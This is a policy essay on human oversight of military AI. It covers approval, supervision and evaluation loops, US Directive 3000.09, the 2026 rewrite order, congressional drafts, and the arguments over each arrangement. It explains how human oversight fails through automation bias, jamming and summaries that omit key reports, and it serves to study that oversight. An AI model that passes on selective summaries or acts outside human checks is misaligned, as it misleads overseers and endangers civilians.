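# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight of military AI, and the evaluation that keeps outputs reliable

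## What it means for a person to be in, on or out of the decision loop

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out objects in imagery, summarise intelligence reports, recommend targets and steer weapons. Soldiers, lawyers and engineers describe a person's role in such a system by where they stand in relation to a "loop", the cycle of decisions that ends in an action. With a human in the loop, an output takes effect only after a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop an individual action once someone has activated the system.

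*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) finds the vocabulary in a 1965 review for NASA, which sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. Human Rights Watch applied the labels "in", "on" and "out of the loop" to weapons in 2012, and officials have since used them both to reassure and to warn. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in 2024 that he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision. Admiral Brad Cooper wrote in a March 2026 post that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). These statements can both be true, because Cooper's promise covers only the final decision and leaves open who, or what, makes the decisions leading up to it.

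### One suspected launcher, three arrangements

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) set out the steps for dealing with targets that appear at short notice: find, fix, track, target and engage, followed by an assessment of the damage. Many soldiers call this sequence the kill chain.

Suppose a reconnaissance drone photographs a farming district where a well-drilling rig, a long truck with a mast, is parked beside a barn. Image-recognition software flags the truck as a probable missile launcher (find). Other sensors pinpoint its location and add evidence about what it is (fix). The truck drives off and the drone follows it (track). Staff officers choose a weapon, estimate who else is nearby and check the proposed strike against their rules (target). An armed drone flies to the truck and hits it (engage). Another drone then films the wreck so that analysts can judge what the strike achieved.

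If a person must approve the strike, the armed drone circles until an officer presses a key. The officer studies the picture, notices drill pipes on the truck bed and refuses. If the officer is asleep or busy, or jamming has cut the radio link, the drone circles until its fuel runs low and then leaves. The drilling crew survives, but a real launcher would have survived too and might have fired.

When the officer supervises the drone, the screen shows a thirty-second countdown and an "abort" button. An officer who spots the drill pipes in time can still save the crew. If nobody presses the button, the drone strikes. It also strikes if the link is cut, unless the designers made it break off when it loses contact.

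When the person is out of the loop, the drone has orders to attack launchers inside a set area for the next two hours. It doesn't request approval or show a countdown during which someone could stop the attack. People still chose the area, the hours and the kind of target, and those choices are the only human limits on what it hits.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, base their definitions on this difference in what happens by default. They call a person in the loop a gate, because the process yields no effective output without that person's contribution. They call a person on the loop a switch, because that person can redirect a process that runs anyway. A compulsory signature remains a gate however routine it has become. They note that an influential numbered scale of automation puts the two arrangements on neighbouring levels. At level 5 the computer acts if the human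 approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes in time. If the human doesn't respond, the drilling crew is spared at level 5 but killed at level 6.

Neither default is safe in every situation. A ship's defence against an incoming missile fails if it waits for an officer who does not answer. The time available also matters, because a veto gives a person control only if they can use it in time. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's emergency brake, which acts too fast for a driver to correct it. DiNapoli gives a military example, C-RAM, a US Army gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator authorises the engagement, which formally puts a person in the loop, but a former operator described this step as just pressing the button, close to the limit of human reaction time. Some critics would call the operator of such a system out of the loop.

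DiNapoli, an army lawyer who wants the Pentagon to drop the loop terms, objects that they apply equally to a person who is awake and one who is asleep. They do, but they still mark a practical difference, because a system that needs approval can't act while its approver sleeps, whereas a supervised system carries on while its supervisor sleeps. The objection is stronger when the approver is careless. The drilling crew still die if the officer presses the key every time a light comes on, even though that officer is in the loop by any definition.

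### What software settles before anyone approves

The armed drone is a weapon, while the software that flagged the truck is a decision-support system, which gives a person information or recommendations but does not itself apply force. Such software can replace much staff work. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that a 20-person team in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to do targeting work that had required 2,000 people in 2003.

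Language models, which generate text, are a newer form of decision support. Developments Today's *AI in the Kill Chain* relays one unnamed official's account, in which staff give a model a list of possible targets and ask it to rank them by factors such as where aircraft are. People then review the ranking. Mistakes are easier to look for in the output of Project Maven's older image-recognition software, which draws a labelled box on a picture that an officer can look at. A written summary can't be checked this way, because open-ended text often has no single correct answer, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*.

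Suppose a language model condenses thirty reports about the farming district into one paragraph and leaves out the report in which a villager mentions a drilling crew. Every sentence in the paragraph is true, but the officer can discover the omission only by reading all thirty reports, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

US commanders distinguish AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. The distinction is clear when a weapon is fired but less clear in the steps before that. Before an officer is asked to approve a strike on a truck, software may have searched 40,000 images, flagged a dozen vehicles, ranked the truck first, written the summary and proposed the weapon. The officer accepts or refuses that one proposal. If the software missed a real launcher in the next valley,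 the officer never receives a request about it, however strict the approval rule is. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people cannot reliably catch errors by reviewing outputs alone, and that an early mistake can pass through all the later steps. Their evidence comes largely from civilian software, but a targeting staff that chains several tools together has the same problem.

Baum and Laux test how independent an approval is by asking whether the person could have reached the same judgement by other means. An officer with the original photograph could, but one who sees only a red symbol on a digital map is relying on the software and would have to find the photograph to judge independently.

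Whether a person is in, on or out of the loop depends on which process the loop is drawn around. In DiNapoli's example of adaptive cruise control, the driver is in the loop if the process is driving the car, and on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead. Combat drones that fly alongside a crewed fighter raise the same difficulty. The US Air Force's idea is that the pilot gives a general instruction, like a quarterback calling a play, and the drones carry it out. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sneak Peek*, staff of the weapons company Anduril describe software that turns such an instruction into separate tasks for several aircraft. The pilot could be called in the loop, but Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, counts a human who only gives the initial order as out of it.

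The dispute mostly goes away once people specify which step they mean. In the launcher case, the officer may be in the loop for the strike, on the loop for the drone's route and out of the loop for sorting images, all within the same 15 minutes.

### Approvers, supervisors and evaluators

An approver and a supervisor each act on one output at a time. An evaluator works outside the decision cycle and measures how well the system and its reviewers perform over many cases.

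In the launcher case, an evaluator might collect 1,000 vehicles that the software flagged over three months, with reference answers giving the best later judgement of what each vehicle was. If the software was wrong about 100 of them and the approvers stopped 70 of those, the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers stop, is 70%, and 30 wrong proposals got through. The evaluator can also sample images in which the software flagged nothing and count the launchers it missed, which no approver had the chance to consider. An officer who handled ten of the thousand cases would probably have met one error or none, and could not work out any of these figures from those cases alone.

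The evaluator cannot save the drilling crew, because evaluation comes after the event. It can only change what happens next, for instance by leading a unit to raise the software's threshold for flagging a vehicle, retrain its officers or withdraw the tool. Baum and Laux class this sort of periodic review as an "asynchronous" way of being on the loop, but someone who can stop a strike needs a different name from someone who can only improve later ones. The distinction depends on whether the check comes before the output takes effect. Someone who must clear each evening's summaries before their release is an approver, even if a slow one, while someone who samples them the next morning, after commanders have read them, is an evaluator.

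One person can hold more than one of these roles, but Baum and Laux warn that someone who has to act for the process to run is poorly placed to criticise it and is exposed to automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. Where the front-line operator is the only plausible overseer in real time, they recommend adding a structurally independent overseer at a higher level who looks at patterns across cases.

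Distance also helps investigators find faults that look like operator error. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors, and the US Navy's investigation blamed the crew. As DiNapoli recounts, the National Transportation Safety Board later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely, which nobody on the bridge that night could have established.

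### How the loop terms fit the US weapon categories

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sorts weapons into categories without using the loop terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of the US Congress, gives the usual translation of those categories into loop terms. The translation is based on what the operator does in selecting and engaging targets, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is.

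| US category | Deciding words in the directive | Nearest loop term |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon system | "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected | Human in the loop |
| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system | Operators have "the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before unacceptable damage occurs | Human on the loop |
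| Autonomous weapon system | "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" | Human out of the loop |

The rows overlap because the directive counts operator-supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, so an official who speaks of an "autonomous weapon system" may well mean one with a person watching it. Some weapons do run without a supervisor. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites the Israeli Harpy, which from the early 1990s could find and attack radar transmitters by itself, and the Russian V2U, which according to Ukrainian intelligence can select and attack targets without an operator.

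The semi-autonomous category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which need no guidance from a person after launch, and homing munitions that lock on to a target only in flight. With these homing munitions, the operator uses tactics and timing to make it likely that the seeker, when it switches on, detects only what the operator selected. The person is in the loop at the target step but may have no part in the engage step.

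The Department of Defense gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example of a "specific target group", and states that a general class or type of target, such as one model of tank, does not qualify. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether the drones may hunt them one by one, because it leaves open how tightly bound a group must be and whether it is still a group after it breaks up. If the drones cannot distinguish the tanks of that formation from others of the same model, they are in practice searching for a type of target, and the commander's approval no longer covers what they hit.

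The table does not cover most of the software in the launcher case, because the directive applies only to weapons. A House committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

### The Altius drone

Anduril's Altius, a small tube-launched drone that carries a warhead in some versions, can fit two categories. Palmer Luckey, the company's founder, says in Michigan Public's *He created Oculus headsets as a teenager* (2024) that the drone can look for targets, identify them and fly into them. A crew can program it before take-off to search for Russian tanks without further guidance from a pilot. Tanks in general are a class of target, so a drone on that mission would be an autonomous weapon under the US definition.

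Other accounts describe much tighter control. Just Security notes that Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator "on the loop", yet its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final decision to engage or abort. The company gave a similar account to The War Zone (*Our First Look At The ALTIUS-700M Loitering Munition Obliterating A Target*, 2024), saying that a person orders the strike once the system has identified a target, and onboard software flies the last stretch. In a 2023 demonstration, one soldier ran a pair of drones, one with sensors and one with a warhead, which searched for signals and found an air-defence missile site. The soldier marked the site as hostile and authorised the strike, and the software then sent the sensor drone to assess the damage without a further order. All of this comes from the manufacturer, and a demonstration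 is weak evidence of what crews do in combat.

The directive's wording allows both descriptions. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets alone, and semi-autonomous if its users *intend* it to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The Altius meets both definitions whenever its crew keep the final decision. Just Security concludes that the choice to let a weapon act matters as much as its technical capacity. That seems right, but it means that nobody can tell which category a weapon belongs to from its hardware alone.

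Jamming can cut the radio link that an approver needs at the moment of decision. Luckey recommends the Altius because it can keep operating without one. If the link fails after the drone has found its target, the drone either abandons the attack or strikes without approval, and someone has to decide before launch which it will do.

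## What military rules require of the human

Published US policy contains no general rule that a person must approve each strike. The Department of Defense governs autonomy in weapons through Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued the first version in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the current public text dates from January 2023. Its central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

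The word "appropriate" has no fixed definition. According to Just Security, US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level of judgment depends on the setting where a weapon operates. "The use of force" also covers more than a single shot. An officer who sends a drone to hunt missile launchers in one valley for two hours has made a judgment about using force, even though nobody will approve the individual attack. That judgment may well be enough in an empty desert but probably isn't among farms where drilling rigs look like launchers, and the directive has no test for telling the two cases apart.

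US policy on autonomous weapons therefore does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Michael Horowitz had the job of updating the directive at the Pentagon in 2022. Yet in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, published in June 2026, an unnamed defence official claims that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The 2023 text contains no such rule. It defines weapons that select and engage targets without further input from an operator, and it names the officials who must approve them. The official may have meant that somebody always decides to launch the weapon, which is true, but most listeners will take the claim to mean much more. The Washington Times (2024) was closer to the wording when it reported that the department reads its policy as allowing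 "the replacement of human beings with human judgment".

The directive is more specific about what operators need in order to use their judgment. The controls must show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will, report the system's status, and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further input from the operator.

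This last rule partly answers the question about a drone like the Altius that loses its radio link. Without a link to request input, the drone must end its attack if continuing would take it outside its permitted area or past its time limit. Within those limits, the directive doesn't forbid it to strike without a link, provided the department has approved the weapon for that kind of use.

### Testing and senior review

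Every weapon the directive covers must pass tests, whether it is semi-autonomous or autonomous and however the department bought it. Engineers check the hardware and software against their specifications. Testers then try the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an adaptive adversary, and look for unexpected behaviour. If the weapon contains AI, they must also confirm that its developers can quickly reprogram it with new data. After fielding, changes to the software require new tests of its critical safety features.

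The directive sets no numerical limit on unintended engagements. It aims to reduce them to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job, and does not require the lowest possible risk, which a force could achieve by never attacking. The officials who approve a weapon therefore have to decide how many mistaken attacks are acceptable.

Fewer weapons need the second safeguard, a review by senior officials. Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. Before fielding, the officials must verify, among other things, that the controls, training and doctrine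 have been shown to allow appropriate human judgment, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that someone is monitoring for changes in its environment, data and use.

Three versions of the armed drone from the launcher case show where the review applies. A drone that circles until an officer approves the strike is semi-autonomous and doesn't need the review, as long as it has no mode in which its users intend it to act alone. A drone that strikes after a thirty-second countdown needs the review even though it has an abort button, because it goes out to attack. A drone that hunts for two hours with nobody watching also needs the review.

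Supervised weapons are exempt from the review only when they defend bases, vehicles and ships with people aboard, or deployed uncrewed craft, and only when their targets are "materiel", meaning equipment. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles under a sailor's supervision can therefore skip the review, but it would need review if its makers adapted it to select people as targets. A separate exemption covers autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as some jammers do.

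An exempt weapon still has to meet the judgment standard and pass its tests. The same is true when the deputy secretary of defence waives the senior review for an urgent military need, because the waiver clause covers only the review requirements.

The public does not know how often officials approve or reject weapons or grant waivers. A Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Just Security found no report that the US military has authorised a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but also no direct statement from the department that it hasn't. Outsiders can therefore tell from the directive that a reviewer should have asked whether operators can exercise judgment, but not what answer the reviewer accepted. Congress may learn somewhat more. ETO AGORA, a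 database of AI laws and bills, lists a provision under which the secretary of defence must tell the defence committees about any waiver within 30 days, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. The notice may include a classified annex.

### Software that recommends but does not fire

The directive covers only weapons, so it does not require anyone to show that the officer in the launcher case can understand the software's ranking, or that anyone tested the summary tool against an enemy who plants false reports. This holds as long as the department treats such tools as separate from the armed drone.

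The department's AI ethical principles, which the secretary of defence adopted in 2020, apply to all of its AI. They call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", well-defined uses, testing throughout a system's life and the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. The directive repeats these principles for weapons and adds named reviewers and two approval points. It does not require these reviews or approvals for decision-support systems, so a unit could adopt a target-ranking tool without any of the three senior officials hearing of it. Legal experts told CNN in 2026 that the speed at which AI helps commanders make lethal decisions raises new questions about when, and how often, a person needs to be involved.

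Software that plans is harder to classify. The company Scale AI has promoted "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan, test and carry out several steps in a row and offer commanders courses of action. According to Just Security, it is unclear where this would fall in the Pentagon's categories. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole software kill chain as a weapon system.

That proposal would close the gap. But if every database query and map layer that feeds a strike counts as part of a weapon, three of the Pentagon's busiest officials would have to review a great deal of ordinary office software, and they would presumably examine each item less closely. A narrower version might cover only tools that nominate or rank targets, since an error in those tools changes which targets the approver sees.

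### The June 2026 order to rewrite the directive

President Trump ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war, as the administration now calls the secretary of defence, 90 days to finish it and requires a review every year after that. CSIS notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before.

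The deadline passed on 3 September, and no news outlet seems to have reported a finished revision. The department may have missed the date or issued the update quietly, as it did with a new targeting doctrine that spring. The 2023 text remains the latest public version.

The memorandum gives some idea of what the president wants from the update. Agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and ensure, with supporting tests, that all the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. These requirements cover decision-support systems as well as weapons. The White House defines "controllability" as people's ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. A supervisor with a stop button would meet that definition even if nobody approved the system's actions beforehand, and arguably so would an evaluator who corrects the system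 afterwards.

The memorandum does not use the phrase "human in the loop". It mentions "human oversight" once, in a complaint that America's competitors show little regard for it. A clause on accountability holds commanders at every level answerable for respecting civil liberties and privacy, but does not mention mistaken strikes. Officials had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. They may classify these methods, so outsiders may never learn how strict the tests are.

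Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that 90 days was enough time to study the risks. Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the revised directive would prevent friendly fire involving either weapons or targeting recommendations. He also warned that an enemy could manipulate a hastily fielded system to cause such an incident, hoping that an ally would then restrict US bases or flights. In DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Gallego credits the existing directive with ensuring that weapons work as intended, stay within a set area, allow for termination and resist manipulation. However, only an operator-supervised weapon must, by definition, let a person end an attack already under way.

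Horowitz was less worried, and told NOTUS that the military has its own reasons to want reliable weapons. That argument is persuasive for faults that endanger the user, such as a missile that turns back on its launcher, but weaker for a fault that leads a unit to hit the wrong truck, because the unit may never find out that it did.

### The unpublished targeting doctrine

Doctrine tells staffs how to plan and carry out operations, so it bears on daily work more directly than a directive on acquiring weapons. The Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine in April 2026, according to Amoussou (2026), *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, a report based on internal documents that Bloomberg had seen. According to Amoussou, the new version opens the way to a larger role for AI in designating targets. The Pentagon has not released this version, and the public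 can read only the 2018 edition.

In *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, Wondrasek (2026) quotes a few phrases from the new doctrine. The article appeared on a software company's website and relies on Bloomberg's reporting, so it is weak evidence for the exact wording. According to Wondrasek, the doctrine describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" as an evolution from today's "human in the loop" systems. Wondrasek concludes that the commander's role has changed from starting strikes to monitoring them.

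The quoted phrase is too short to support that conclusion, because "action" can mean many things. Software initiates an action when it turns a drone's camera towards a suspicious truck or sends a planner a recommendation, but in either case an officer may still have to approve the strike. In Wondrasek's own description, commanders supervise "AI-generated target recommendations", which have no effect until somebody accepts them.

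If the phrase covers strikes, the weapons would be operator-supervised autonomous weapons, and any sent out to attack would need the senior review. New doctrine alone cannot remove that requirement, because the directive requires the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to write doctrine on such weapons that is consistent with the directive.

The other quoted passages are more cautious. The doctrine warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas, though Wondrasek says it supplies no ethical guidelines for resolving them. If the quotations are accurate, under the doctrine people would supervise more and approve less. The idea isn't new at the Pentagon. Colonel Matt Strohmeyer told reporters in 2024 that the department was moving from human-driven decisions to human-supervised actions, according to The Washington Times.

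### What Congress proposed

Members of Congress responded by trying to write some of the Pentagon's rules into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence policy bill on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement and spell out some of what that involves. The draft would change the 2023 directive's terms as follows.

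| Subject | 2023 directive | Senate committee's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Permits unsupervised weapons after senior review | Systems must allow human operators to supervise them |
| Stopping an attack | A weapon that cannot stay within its limits breaks off or asks for input | Systems must include methods for intervention or termination |
| Manual control | Clear procedures for switching functions on and off | Fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control |
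| Monitoring data | "Transparent feedback on system status" | Adequate monitoring data for the people in control |
| Records | Technology and data sources that the relevant staff can audit | Records of the data and logic behind target selection |
| Senior review | Department policy | Law |
| Incidents | Data collection after fielding, as the test director instructs | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |

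The clauses on supervision and stopping could change the most, depending on how the Pentagon interprets them. A weapon with a working abort button can satisfy a rule that systems must *allow* supervision, even if nobody is at the controls. A rule that every covered system must have a means of intervention is stricter, because a "fire and forget" missile usually can't be recalled. Jamming would create the same problem for a drone, because operators may be unable to use its manual controls, however good they are.

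The clauses on records and incidents would matter most to evaluators. If an officer refuses to strike the drilling rig, nobody can count the case towards a catch rate unless the unit keeps the image, the software's confidence score and a record of the refusal. A repository that includes near misses could preserve such cases, but units would have to recognise and report them.

The committee still largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would also have the Pentagon's operational test office check these weapons, though the department had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

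According to NOTUS, one clause in the Senate text would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without the "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". This would extend beyond weapons to the planning software that the directive leaves out, but the text doesn't define what the judgment would consist of. A planner could claim to comply after reading only the summary or all thirty reports behind it.

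The House Armed Services Committee approved a shorter version on 5 June. The Arms Control Association reports that it would have the Pentagon update its own directive, and that it covers many of the same issues in less detail and with more deference to the department. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that this draft would extend the directive to mission planning. The House approach would let officials tighten or loosen the rules quickly. That speed matters to Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who told NOTUS that new technology can make a policy outdated within six months.

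Neither text was law that summer, and the Arms Control Association saw an "uncertain path" to final passage for the Senate's rules. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a hearing on 16 September warned lawmakers that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-supported decisions. Their warning applies to both drafts, which contain a good deal about what a person must be able to do but very little about how well the person must do it.

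### The nuclear exception

US policy has explicitly required a human in the loop only for nuclear weapons. DiNapoli quotes a White House rule that bars agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, or to stop using them. Because the rule includes "informing," it covers decision support, such as the software used to tell a president whether missiles are on their way, as well as the launch itself.

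The rule may no longer be in force. It comes from a framework that accompanied President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, and Trump's memorandum rescinds the 2024 memorandum along with its "associated guidance". DiNapoli, writing in July 2026, still treats the rule as current, and the administration may have kept or replaced it in classified guidance. The Senate draft would write a narrower ban into law, on using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well.

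### Allied policies and the UN talks

Allied governments have chosen similar wording. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, compares the policies of Australia's coalition partners. The United States asks for appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and the United Kingdom asks for "appropriate human oversight" in JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence publication of November 2024. In its 2021 principles, NATO calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and for clear human responsibility.

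The British and NATO texts apply to military AI in general, so they cover decision-support systems that Directive 3000.09 leaves out, but they are no more exact about the person's role. "Oversight" could describe an officer who approves each strike, one who watches a screen with an abort button, or an evaluator who reads last month's results. In a coalition, a British officer could supervise an American drone under one phrase while its American commander works under another, and neither phrase would specify who has to press the key. The essay in The Cove includes five draft procedures for individual units because the army's formal doctrine did not yet include any.

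Many other states want a treaty. They and most campaigners prefer the term "meaningful human control", under which a person must understand each use of force and be able to control it. According to Just Security, this term is as ambiguous as the American "appropriate levels". But it sets a different default, because the American term leaves room for a commander to decide everything in advance.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2013, and a formal group of experts began work after a decision in 2016. Disagreement over what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon has hindered the talks. The group's draft text calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combining the American term, "judgement", with the campaigners' term, "control". In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis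 of that draft. The talks concern weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, so even a binding treaty on these lines would probably not cover software that ranks targets for an officer to approve.

Governments gave the experts until the convention's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026 to formulate elements of an international instrument, but did not decide whether it would be binding. The United States prefers non-binding commitments, and Wondrasek reports that China and Russia resist binding rules.

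## The arguments for approval, supervision and control set in advance

The official standards require people to exercise judgment but do not specify when. Some soldiers, lawyers and philosophers want a person to approve every use of force. Others think supervision is enough. Still others trust control set in advance, through design, testing and limits on where, when and against what a weapon may operate.

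### Approval of every strike

The legal case for approval is that the laws of war bind people. Those who plan or decide on an attack must tell fighters from civilians, weigh the expected civilian harm against the military gain, and take precautions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes these laws, holds in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine. Whether an attack is lawful can change within seconds. A soldier who surrenders becomes protected, and a barn is a military target only because of how somebody is using it. An officer who decides just before the strike can take such changes into account.

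The moral case would stand even if machines made fewer mistakes than people. The ICRC argues that delegating life-and-death decisions diminishes the moral agency of the people who use the weapon and the dignity of the people they attack. Its paper *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026) describes the victim as "a thing to be processed". With artillery, the gunner at least chooses what to fire at, although the shell cannot consider its victims either.

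Approval also gives investigators someone to question. According to DiNapoli, the scholar and campaigner Peter Asaro considers a lethal decision legitimate only if a trained, well-informed person is accountable for it and has had enough time to deliberate.

Few approvers in a busy headquarters would meet Asaro's conditions. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that an officer can confirm the software's reasoning only by redoing its analysis, which gives up most of the time the software saved. The article accepts that a quick check can catch blunders no human would make. Under pressure, though, the check can become just a signature, which delays the decision without making it safer.

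In the article's clearest example, which involves no AI, Microsoft had American "digital escorts" enter changes that engineers in China had written for government cloud systems. The arrangement was meant to satisfy Pentagon restrictions on foreign nationals, but the escorts often did not understand what they were entering. An approver in that position may still take the blame for a design fault, a pattern the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

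The ICRC does not ask for human approval of every strike. Its proposal for a two-tier treaty, restated in August (ICRC, 2026), would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. It would restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration, scale and situation, and the ICRC's position paper also calls for human supervisors who can intervene. In effect, a person would choose each human target, while weapons aimed at equipment could act under supervision. The ban on weapons that target people would come early, since Al-Monitor (2026) reports that experts know of no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons to target people directly.

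### Supervision, speed and the opponent who does not wait

The case for supervision is strongest in missile defence. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who then led the US command that defends North America, told senators in 2020 that some systems had to move to a "human on the loop" to work at "the speed of relevance", as DiNapoli recounts. In a large salvo, operators also have many missiles to deal with at once. In a report on Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, Defense One (2025) quotes an unnamed conference attendee who saw both "a quantity challenge" and "a time challenge". At the Space and Missile Defense Symposium, Dan Wald of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton proposed that people supervise the firing of interceptors instead of taking an active part in each engagement.

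The Cipher Brief also makes the speed argument about the enemy: if one side waits for approval and the other doesn't, the review step can become the reason the first side loses. The article's figures come from computer security, where an industry tracker measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that exploits it. That average fell to about a year around 2021, to a month in 2025, and to less than a day in 2026, so a defender who takes two days to approve a repair is now often too late.

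These figures support automatic software repair more strongly than automatic strikes. An administrator can usually undo a bad patch, and the article calls for different rules for reversible and irreversible actions. Urgency also varies. An incoming missile may leave less than a minute to respond, whereas a drone can often circle above a parked truck while an officer asks for another photograph.

Officials sometimes use "speed" in a different sense. The Department of War (2026) issued its AI strategy on 9 January, and Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes Secretary Pete Hegseth's statement there that "speed wins". Hegseth meant how fast the armed forces learn and adopt AI. He judged moving too slowly a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning systems that do not quite do what their users want. Someone who agrees with him on all of this can still require an officer to approve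 each strike.

The speed argument can count against human supervision as well as human approval. Lisa Porter, a former Pentagon research official, holds that defence against hypersonic salvos needs command systems that decide without human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). According to Defense Daily, Hegseth has said that a Golden Dome test "autonomously cued, targeted, and eliminated" every threat, but his statement does not show whether anyone could have stopped the system.

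Even when there is time for a veto, the supervisor must notice that something is wrong and have the opportunity and means to stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) calls the first monitoring and the second intervention. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, call passive monitoring insufficient, because people who oversee a capable system think less deeply about each action and come to treat what the machine does as normal. They propose fixed review points and compulsory human checkpoints when an operation crosses set escalation thresholds. This would bring back approval for the gravest decisions, along with the delay that supervision was supposed to avoid.

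### Control set in advance

Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even when nobody is watching it (Wood, 2026), just as someone who sets a thermostat controls a room's temperature although the thermostat switches the heating on and off by itself. Wood adopts a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people write the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. On this view, control requires people only in the policy loop.

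Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, engine noise and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep the weapon away from building sites and farmland, or launch it at night when farmers are indoors. The commander can also require several sensors to agree, raise the software's confidence threshold for an attack, and load a list of markings that identify what it must never strike. In the launcher case, a rule that excluded the farming district would have saved the drilling crew regardless of how alert the officer was.

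Wood then uses this argument against approval. A commander who launches a weapon that nobody can recall has to think beforehand about bystanders, limits and what could go wrong. An officer who receives a ranked list of targets starts from the machine's assessment of the situation and may defer to it. Wood calls the first use "will-extending" and the second "will-offloading". The argument assumes competent commanders who act in good faith, and Wood would probably rule out weapons that keep learning in the field.

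Michael Santoro, a professor of management, makes a more practical case at the Modern War Institute. In his example, soldiers have a report linking a threat to a white van, and a white van appears. If they fire readily they will kill innocent drivers, if they hesitate they will miss some attackers, and no threshold for firing eliminates both errors. Santoro wants commanders and lawyers to set the balance beforehand, in doctrine and design, because an exhausted operator's judgment will vary from day to day. Operators would still watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong, but would not second-guess individual engagements. Responsibility would extend to designers, testers and buyers, and would follow military law's existing distinctions between mistake, negligence and intent.

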